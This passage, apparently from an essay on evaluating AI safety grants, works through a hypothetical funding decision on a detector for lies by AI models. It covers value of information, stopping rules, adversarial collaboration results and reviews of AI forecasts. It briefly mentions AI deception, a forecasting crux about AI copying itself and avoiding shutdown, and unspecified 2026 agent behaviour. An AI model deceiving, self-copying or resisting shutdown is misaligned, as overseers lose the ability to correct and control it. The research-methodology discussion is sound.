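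The foundation then asks the company and two universities about their plans, and estimates a 60% chance that someone else would build much the same detector in time. In that case the grant would cause neither the benefit nor the harm, so the foundation multiplies both by 0.4, which leaves 0.15 points. That may still be worth $2 million, but only if the foundation has no better use for the money.

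If other funders have already turned the proposal down, the unilateralist's curse is a reason to lower the estimate further. Bostrom and colleagues compare the curse to an auction, in which sensible bidders bid less because the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, to help researchers analyze their own safety papers. One part covers how the work would reduce existential risk, including the dangers it addresses directly, the indirect factors it improves and how fragile its results are. The other part covers whether the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. In this part, researchers also have to describe a way their work could speed up capabilities or bring the danger closer.

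The sheet is quick to complete and makes possible harms harder to leave out. Its weakness is that the people who fill it in also want to publish the paper. It is therefore most useful when given to a critic, who can start with the vaguest answer.

### What it is worth paying to find out

The foundation can test a single link before it pays for the whole project. To find out whether the managers would delay a release, it could spend perhaps $20,000 interviewing staff and asking the company for a written commitment. If the managers wouldn't delay, the project is nearly worthless, and the foundation saves $2 million by not funding it. If there is a 30% chance of that answer, a reliable investigation saves $600,000 on average.

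The two-world model, in which a funder splits its budget between two possible dangers, gives a more general answer. A funder who gives world A a probability *q* and splits the money in the best way gets an expected value of √(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²). If it first spends a share *c* of its budget to learn for certain which world it is in, it can put the rest into the right line and get √(1 − *c*). The two are equal when

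*c* = 1 − *q*² − (1 − *q*)² = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

At *q* = 0.5 this comes to half the budget.

Real investigations are worth less because they can give the wrong answer. The table shows the largest share of the budget worth paying for a test that identifies the true world with a given accuracy:

| Accuracy of the test | Funder with even odds | Funder who is 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 18% |
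| 90% | 39% | 7% |
| 80% | 26% | 2.5% |
| 60% | 4% | 0.2% |

The result of a good test can also come too late, after the funder has spent most of the money, or be ambiguous, as it was in Anthropic's long trial on biological weapons.

The right-hand column shows that a funder who is 90% sure of world A has little reason to pay for an 80% accurate test, because even an unfavourable result would leave it thinking that world A was more likely. If the evidence supports even odds, the same test is worth about ten times as much as this funder would pay. Overconfidence therefore makes people misallocate money and refuse to pay for the test that would correct them. This is a good reason for funders to set aside a small, fixed share of their budget for such tests, however sure they feel.

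Information is worth gathering only if it could change a decision. A funder who would move money between causes depending on the probability of an AI catastrophe therefore has a reason to estimate it. Many of McLean's interviewees complained that asking for this probability is unhelpful, since someone could spend a whole career refining the number without doing anything about the problem. They are right about anyone who would do the same work at 5% as at 20%.

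The foundation writes two stopping rules into the grant. The team will stop after six months if the detector misses more than a third of known lies in a model it was not built on, or if the company has not agreed in writing to delay a release when the detector raises an alarm. People judge a disappointing result more honestly if they have said beforehand what would count as one. Rules like these might have shortened some research programmes that ran for years before their premises weakened.

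### An opponent's view

The foundation next asks a security researcher, who thinks misuse is the main danger, to argue against the grant. Critics with a different view can catch errors that colleagues share. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Afghanistan, aimed at a supposed suicide bomber, killed ten civilians. The Defense Department's review concluded that a "red team" assigned to challenge the decision might have prevented the strike, according to *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams*.

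It helps to sort the critic's objections by type. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about a popular podcast's arguments over AI risk, divides the premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The security researcher might ask whether a misleading but true answer counts as a lie (definitional), whether the company runs any such tests now (factual), whether an alarm would delay a release (causal), and whether a charity should pay for a rich company's safety work (moral). An experiment can help with the factual and causal questions. The team can settle the definitional question by choosing a definition, but no experiment will answer the moral one.

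The foundation shouldn't expect to convert its critic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week attempt to change minds in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The organisers recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. All the concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy (which paid for the project) and others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions.

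Participants read background material, debated online and by video, and made forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31. Their main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

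| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small shift in the concerned group came partly from events outside the debate. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because officials and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

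Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%.

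The table suggests that much of the disagreement was about speed. Both groups expected very capable AI this century and gave fairly similar odds of severe harm within 1,000 years. But the sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted.

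Bostrom and colleagues cite a theorem by Robert Aumann that helps explain this. Two perfectly rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start from the same probabilities and each knows the other's current estimate. The participants seem to have started from different assumptions about how the world changes, so the theorem did not apply to them. Eight weeks of argument about AI did little to change those assumptions.

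The result is less discouraging than it looks. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds. The participants in the AI project also learned which evidence mattered to each side. Sceptics cared most about demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and about lethal technologies, while the concerned group cared most about progress in alignment. A demonstration is therefore more likely to persuade sceptical officials than a longer argument. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents in 2026 came close to such a demonstration, though it may not have met the terms of the 2023 question.

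Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. This can be sensible if the peers have seen new evidence, but it could also be deference. The organisers thought new evidence was the more likely explanation but did not test this. The project was small. The organisers had also chosen participants who strongly disagreed, so more moderate people might have changed their views more. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis*) later discussed the limits of this kind of collaboration.

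One sceptic thought a 1% chance of a disaster that killed 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. For the lie detector, the foundation can likewise ignore the critic's overall estimate of AI risk. It needs her to identify the step most likely to fail and propose a test of it. She suggests giving the company a detector with a planted false alarm and recording what the managers do. The foundation would learn more from this than from a written promise, provided senior staff at the company agree to the exercise.

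### Learning from past forecasts

Anyone reviewing a project afterwards must guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was predictable all along. The best protection is a dated record of the original probabilities. Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) is a good example because she published her assumptions and said which ones she trusted least.

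Cotra estimated how much computation developers would need to train such a system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when they could afford it. Her median date was around 2050. A 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces most of the error to the predicted growth rate of effective computation, which counts both extra chips and better methods. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who later extended her model, expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, it grew about 10.7-fold a year. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second.

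Cotra's estimates were close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would become cheaper. But better methods made training about 200% more efficient each year, while she had assumed 30%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, whose results imply gains of about 68% a year, and chose less than half that rate partly because she expected slower progress on a broader task. She acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

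Events have refuted the growth rate, so the 2050 date is now poorly supported, though it is still too far off for events to have refuted it. With Epoch's figures, Davidson's model gives 2030. Many forecasters find that date plausible, but events haven't confirmed it.

Cotra's first revision did not correct the main error. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, and her main reason was that AI would need to automate only AI research, not science in general, to transform the world. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, came closer to the error when he pointed out that the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for very uncertain quantities. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider typical. A reviewer can look for the same weakness in any plan by asking which assumption affects the answer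 most and has been studied least. In the lie detector proposal, it is the assumption that managers will be willing to wait.

In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, made another forecast that soon looked too low. Her median forecast was that by the end of the year AI agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. She had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, whereas the pace of 2025 alone would have given her 54 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. She also doubted that METR could create tasks long enough to measure such abilities, so nobody may ever be able to check either forecast properly.

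Superforecasters have made the same kind of mistake. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved. This is a reason to give less weight to the sceptics' near-term forecasts in the adversarial collaboration. It is a weaker reason to discount their extinction forecasts, since an AI system can do well on a mathematics test without being any closer to causing extinction.

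Correcting for all this by always expecting faster progress would be a mistake. When the AI Futures Project graded the predictions *AI 2027* had made for 2025, it found measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario places two years away would take about three. By mid-2026 the project's forecast timelines had shortened slightly again, and it said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was somewhat more confident in them because its model and evidence had improved. Because the project graded its own predictions, outsiders should check the results, and the scenario is specific enough for them to do so.

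### Good forecasts and good choices

A person can forecast well and still choose badly. Musk was right that AI would become enormously important, and by his own account he then helped to speed it up. By contrast, Cotra forecast dates that were too late, but someone who had followed her choice of topics would have done well. In a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, Rob Wiblin told her that many issues she had raised two and a half years earlier now seemed much more important, including METR's tests of what AI can do on its own. This was praise from a friendly interviewer rather than a systematic score.

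A funder should keep two records. The first compares forecasts with events. The second compares what grants were supposed to achieve with what they did achieve, and with what would probably have happened without them. The second is harder to keep but matters more, because a grant can be worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

A single project is weak evidence about anyone's judgement. If the managers ignore the alarm, the foundation may have been wrong to give that link a 70% chance, or it may have been unlucky. Eight grants with five links each make 40 estimates. If every estimate is 70% and the links are independent, about 28 links should hold, give or take three. If only 20 hold, the foundation has probably been overconfident. Links within a project tend to fail together, so the foundation would need more grants to be sure.

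### Who should do how much

Most researchers will never have 40 estimates to grade, but they can run most of the other checks alone and change direction quickly. A researcher with no opponent to consult can predict what a well-known critic would say about the plan, then check by reading the critic's work or asking them. The forum post about fellowships suggests spending about five hours a week studying one senior researcher closely enough to make such predictions.

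Grantmakers see many projects, so they can learn from the average results and pay for tests that no single team would run. They also create an incentive to hide bad results, because a team that reports a failed test may lose its funding. To reduce that incentive, a grantmaker could promise that any team that ends a project under its own stopping rule will be paid for six more months to plan something else.

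Policymakers need the most caution because their rules are slow to repeal and bind people who disagree with them. They can write a test of their view into the law. For example, a compute threshold could expire after three years unless regulators show that it identified models that later evaluations found dangerous. Companies that the law would restrict are useful critics because they know the most about their own systems. They also have the most to gain from a weak law, so policymakers need independent critics too.

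Three weeks of checking takes up about 3% of a two-year project, and is worthwhile if it has more than a 3% chance of replacing a worthless project with a good one. In a ten-week fellowship, the same three weeks take up 30% of the time, so the chance would have to be above 30%. Fellows could do most of the checking before they arrive, or mentors could give them a written theory of change to criticize in the first few days.

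Some of McLean's interviewees think the field already does too much of this. When McLean asked Ngo for a theory of change for basic research on AI, Ngo replied that he could make one up but mostly tries not to. He thinks understanding helps in ways nobody can predict, and that the history of science consists of failed plans and accidental discoveries.

Ngo's point is strong for exploratory research, where anyone listing five links with probabilities would mostly be making them up. It is much weaker for a lie detector, which prevents a catastrophe only if particular people use it in a particular way. Even exploratory researchers can check who else is working on their question and whether the results could do harm, and each check takes less than three weeks.
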